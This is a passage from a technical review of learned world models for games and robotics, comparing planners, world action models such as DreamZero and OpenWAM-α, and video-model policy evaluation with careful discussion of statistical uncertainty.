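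A single model trained on all 26 games behaved more predictably. Once it was large enough to fit its training data, increasing its size to as much as about 1.2 billion parameters never raised the error in any game. Kim argues that the variety of games keeps the model from overfitting to any one of them. The shared model also had 26 times more data, though preliminary tests with a fixed training budget showed the same pattern.

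At equal size, models trained on a single game still had lower error than the shared model, which has to divide its capacity between games. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that ScaleZero, a planning agent that learns all 26 games together, had a higher mean score than 26 separately trained agents but a lower median. This suggests that large gains in some games outweighed losses in others.

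In Kim's experiments, models with lower prediction error also produced better policies. Policies trained entirely inside the best single-game models reached a median of 77 percent of the performance of the expert that supplied the data, on a scale where random play scores zero. In Amidar, where larger models predicted worse, a policy trained in a 12-layer model beat one trained in a larger model. Policies also tended to do better in games where a separate reward predictor was more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), so errors in the dynamics were probably not the only limit on performance. None of these tests involved a game outside the training set.

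### Planning in a domain left out of training

In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept a whole domain, the simulated kitchen RoboCasa, for testing. Robots and simulators represent actions with different numbers, which makes it hard to train one dynamics model on all of them. Song and colleagues turned the numbers into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up" and built their predictor from a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it on seven sets of robot and simulator recordings, along with captioned videos and pairs of edited images.

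The table gives planning success in percent. DINO-WM and JEPA-WMs, a group of similar planners, had separate models for the different training domains.

| Test | DINO-WM | JEPA-WMs | LaLa-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 65.6 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Point maze | 59.4 | 60.4 | 56.2 |
| Average of five familiar simulated tasks | 62.3 | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| RoboCasa, reaching (zero-shot) | 18.8 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
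| RoboCasa, placing (zero-shot) | 21.9 | 31.2 | 46.9 |

LaLa-World did best on both unseen tasks, but the lead is uncertain. At placing, the next best was V-JEPA 2-AC, another latent planner, with 34.4 percent. The 12.5-point difference is about one standard error. RoboCasa also uses the same make of robot arm as DROID, one of the training sets, so the training data included some similar arm movements, though not the kitchen.

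LaLa-World differs from the models it is compared with in both its predictor and its data, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of joint training. In a narrower test of the broader data, including the images and videos raised the average planning score from 59.3 to 61.6. When Song and colleagues reworded the actions, for example by writing "robot hand" for "gripper", the score fell to 52.5 without that data but only to 61.0 with it. The extra data therefore helped more with unfamiliar wording than with planning in general.

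Song and colleagues also ran the dynamics models of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the five familiar tasks, where the models averaged 30.2 and 17.7 percent, respectively. The researchers trained both without rewards, which removes two of the three signals that TD-MPC2 normally learns from, so these scores are weak evidence of how either agent performs with its usual training.

The planning tests had no model-free baseline, but a second experiment tested whether the world model improves a policy. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same network to choose actions from demonstrations, starting from random weights, the original language model or LaLa-World. With 50 demonstrations per RoboCasa task, the policies succeeded 55.5, 56.8 and 57.3 percent of the time, respectively. On LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks, they succeeded 94.1, 95.7 and 97.7 percent of the time. Learning to predict the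 effects of actions raised the success rate in both cases, but the gain over the original language model was only half a percentage point in RoboCasa, the domain absent from the world model's training.

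## Evidence from physical robots

Almost all the agents described so far acted in games or simulators, where a test can run thousands of times. With a physical robot, someone usually has to reset the objects after every attempt, so most tests have tens of trials.

Researchers have planned with learned video predictions on physical robots since at least 2017, when Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine introduced visual foresight. Their model predicted the video that would follow from each of many candidate pushes, and the robot arm made the push predicted to bring chosen pixels closest to their targets. The arm could push objects that were not in the training data. In 2022, the DayDreamer project trained Dreamer on physical robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour, and to withstand pushes in about ten more minutes. This was a strong result for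 sample efficiency, but it did not test zero-shot generalization.

### Planning toward a goal image in a new laboratory

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner trained mostly on video, with a little robot data. Its billion-parameter encoder first learned to predict missing parts of videos. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter dynamics model on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public dataset of a Franka robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts, and the model received no rewards or task descriptions. The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), predicts how the latent state changes when the gripper moves, turns, opens or closes.

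Like DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC uses the cross-entropy method to plan toward the latent state of a goal image, and it replans after every action. In the tests, each plan was only one action long, and one action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres, so prediction errors had little chance to compound.

The researchers tested the planner on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy pre-trained on over a million robot trajectories and then fine-tuned on all of DROID to reach goal images. In the second lab, they also planned with Cosmos, a video generator fine-tuned on DROID. The table shows success rates in percent.

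| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 | not given | not given |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 | not given | not given |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
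| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The gaps between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo on the cup tasks are too large to be due to chance. But the two agents differ in their encoders and pre-training data as well as in whether they plan. Comparing V-JEPA 2-AC with a policy trained on the same frozen encoder would have shown how much planning contributed.

Smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, because five successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 24 to 76 percent. V-JEPA 2-AC also succeeded more often at placing the box than at only grasping it. Since placing requires a grasp, chance or the trial setup may have affected the results.

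For the pick-and-place tasks, the experimenters supplied two intermediate goal images, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner switched between goals after a fixed number of steps, so it did not have to divide the long task into stages itself.

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action on one graphics processor, compared with 4 minutes for Cosmos, which examined a tenth as many candidates. A pick-and-place attempt with 18 actions therefore needs about 5 minutes of computation with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos.

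*V-JEPA 2* lists three main limits. First, the model has to infer from the image which way the gripper will move, and this can fail when the camera doesn't show the robot's base. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one, so the zero-shot result applies to a new lab with a suitably placed camera. Second, longer plans would bring back compounding error and make the search much larger. Third, goals have to be given as images, though people would often find it easier to describe them in words.

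### Models that predict video and actions together

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. It usually starts from a model trained on images and text, then learns from recordings of people operating robots. A world action model starts from a video generator instead. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how it trains on future observations as well as actions.

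One such model is DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It learns a joint prediction that has two factors:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) · p(actions | past, video)

A single network learns two factors. The first predicts a video of the robot carrying out the instruction, and the second is an inverse model that recovers the actions from that video.

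DreamZero generates one future that fits the instruction, along with the matching actions, rather than searching over actions as a planner does. By the definitions used for Dreamer and MuZero, it is closer to a policy that uses prediction as a training signal.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless regard DreamZero's predicted video as an implicit plan. They found that most of its failures began with errors in the video, which the robot then followed closely. The model generates 1.6 seconds of video at a time. After the robot acts, real images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in one segment do not become inputs to the next.

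Video prediction may instead help mainly by improving the network's representation. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a world action model in simulation. The part that produced actions needed access to the predicted frames during training, but finishing the video before producing the actions did not help at test time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as support for the representation explanation, and Anand and colleagues' results with MuZero on Procgen also suggested it.

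Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World-Value-Action Model*, added a form of planning to a world action model. They used a value function to score predicted futures, then repeatedly shifted the sampling toward futures with higher scores. They argue that sampling whole futures from a trained generator is more efficient than sampling action sequences, because the share of random action sequences that a robot could sensibly carry out shrinks exponentially with their length.

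### DreamZero on new tasks and robots

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of people operating the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places such as homes, shops and offices. They compared it with two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5. One version of each VLA had already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots, and another had no earlier robot training. Every version then trained on the same 500 hours as DreamZero, with the same batch size and number of steps.

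The AgiBot tests used new locations and new objects. Each model had 80 trials on familiar tasks and 80 on new ones, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. In a separate experiment, a version of DreamZero trained only on DROID attempted 20 new tasks with a Franka arm, twice each. The table shows average progress through each task, in percent.

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
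|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 62.2 | 27.4 | Near 0 |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5 | 16.3 | Under 1 |
| Franka, new tasks | 49 | 33 | Not tested |

These differences are large, but the progress scores include credit for partly completed tasks. On the Franka arm, DreamZero fully completed 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5, and gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues saw the VLAs reach for objects and try to grasp them whatever the instruction, which counted as some progress even when the task wasn't completed.

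Model size does not explain DreamZero's lead. In a smaller experiment with easy pick-and-place tasks, DreamZero made 21 percent progress with 5 billion parameters and 50 percent with 14 billion, while VLAs of both sizes made none. However, the VLAs may have failed because they needed longer training or a different method to learn from such varied recordings.

DreamZero and the VLAs with no earlier robot training had matched robot data, but the rest of their pre-training differed. DreamZero started from a video generator trained on web video, while the VLAs started from models trained on images and text. Ye and colleagues varied the data, model size and architecture, but did not train the same video generator to output only actions. Their results therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from starting with a video generator and how much came from continuing to predict video.

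DreamZero's lead over the VLAs was less consistent after further training on individual tasks. In ten trials per task, it did much better than the VLAs at packing fruit, which had 12 hours of recordings, and about as well as the best VLA at folding shirts (33 hours) and clearing a table (40 hours).

Ye and colleagues also tested whether videos of people or of another robot could help the AgiBot. They recorded 72 demonstrations of nine of the new tasks, performed either by people (12 minutes) or by a two-armed robot called the YAM (20 minutes). They then trained DreamZero on the videos without action labels. Its average progress rose from 38.3 percent to 54.3 percent with the human videos and 55.4 percent with the robot videos. The standard errors of these averages are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so each gain is only about 1.2 to 1.4 times its standard error. The tasks were also no longer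 entirely new, since the training videos showed them.

Finally, they moved DreamZero to the YAM itself using 30 minutes of recordings. It still followed instructions and handled objects absent from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The YAM is fairly similar to the AgiBot, since both have two arms with simple grippers.

### Whether the advantage holds elsewhere

Wang and colleagues trained a world action model, OpenWAM-α, on about 6,400 hours of human and robot recordings, then fine-tuned it for several robots. On six tasks with a Franka arm, it succeeded in 99 of 120 trials, compared with 93 for LingBot-VA, another world action model, and 66 for π0.5. OpenWAM-α clearly outperformed π0.5, but its lead over LingBot-VA was only about one standard error.

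A second test used the RoboDojo platform, which has 18 physical tasks for three two-armed robots. OpenWAM-α succeeded 24.4 percent of the time and π0.5 12.8 percent. A third test used an arm and a many-fingered hand, both absent from OpenWAM-α's pre-training. When collecting shuttlecocks under familiar conditions, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and π0.5 in 2 of 10. Under changed conditions, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 4 of 15 trials and π0.5 in 3 of 15, so most of the advantage disappeared. These tests did not control for differences in the models' pre-training data or design.

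In simulation, OpenWAM-α generalized worse than the best VLAs. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and other features of familiar tasks, it scored 69.2 percent, compared with 84.4 for π0.5 and 89.0 for the best VLA. It did especially badly when the camera moved (33.8) or the image was noisy (39.8). Four other world action models scored between 82 and 84 percent, so the whole family does not share this weakness. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the small variety of single-arm recordings in their training data and the sensitivity of pixel-level prediction to such changes. They conclude that generalization depends above all on whether pre-training included data close to the test conditions.

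*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used simulation, but its results were more favourable to world action models. These models were generally robust to noise and to changes in lighting and layout, while VLAs such as π0.5 usually needed more varied robot data and more training objectives to do as well. The world action models took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to make each prediction.

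The V-JEPA 2-AC, DreamZero and OpenWAM-α teams ran the main comparisons themselves, which is a further weakness of the physical trials. They chose most of the tasks and trained or fine-tuned many of the competing models. Even a careful team is likely to know how to tune its own model better than a competitor's. A shared platform with fixed tasks, such as RoboDojo, reduces this problem, but the models still differ in pre-training.

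*World Action Planner* (2026) uses a better control for measuring what a world model adds. Its baseline keeps the same agent, proposed actions and robot controller, but carries out the proposals without first testing and improving them in the world model. Any difference in success then comes from the imagined rollouts and the search. DreamZero's world model can't be removed in this way, because the same network produces the video and the actions.

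### Testing a policy inside a video model

A world model can also help people choose between policies before running them on a robot. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the model generates the next image, and this repeats until a person or another AI system judges whether the task succeeded. This is a demanding test of the model's generalization because it must predict the effects of mistakes as well as good actions.

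The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to evaluate robot policies. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials, which covered eight versions of a vision-language-action (VLA) model and five tasks for a two-armed robot. On 80 combinations of familiar scenes and instructions, the fine-tuned Veo 2 ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

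To test unfamiliar scenes, the researchers edited images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up, then recreated the edited scenes physically. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would lower its success rate the least and the new object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change, but this estimate is imprecise because there were few kinds. The policies were harder to rank on the new objects because they all did badly.

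The model also revealed failures in the policy. In one generated scene, the policy was instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, and it did the same in a physical test with props. However, the rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and the model still had difficulty simulating contact with small objects. In one rollout, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

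Correlations are higher for later models, but a correlation measures only whether predicted and real success rates rise and fall together. If three policies really succeed 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time and a model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is still 1. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 pairs of policy and task, compared with 0.33 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. According to the line fitted to its results, the model would still predict about 11 percent success for a policy that always fails. That figure was 18 percent when the training data included no recordings of failures.

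*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. But its model received the action sequence for each session in advance and predicted what would follow. The policies did not have to respond to generated images, so this was easier than a closed-loop test.

The automated judge can add its own errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its judge was more lenient than people and sometimes gave high scores to videos in which almost nothing had changed.

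Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven video models more strictly, mainly in simulators where they could repeat each trial. They compared five policies within each of 20 two-armed tasks, so differences in task difficulty could not raise the correlation. The best model's predicted success rates correlated at 0.60 on average with the true ones, compared with 0.94 between repeated runs of the simulator. For the stage at which each policy failed, no model's correlation exceeded 0.10, compared with 0.90 for repeated runs.

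The models were also poor at predicting when a small change would make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues collected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeded much more often in one scene than in the other. The models underestimated this difference in 95 percent of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.
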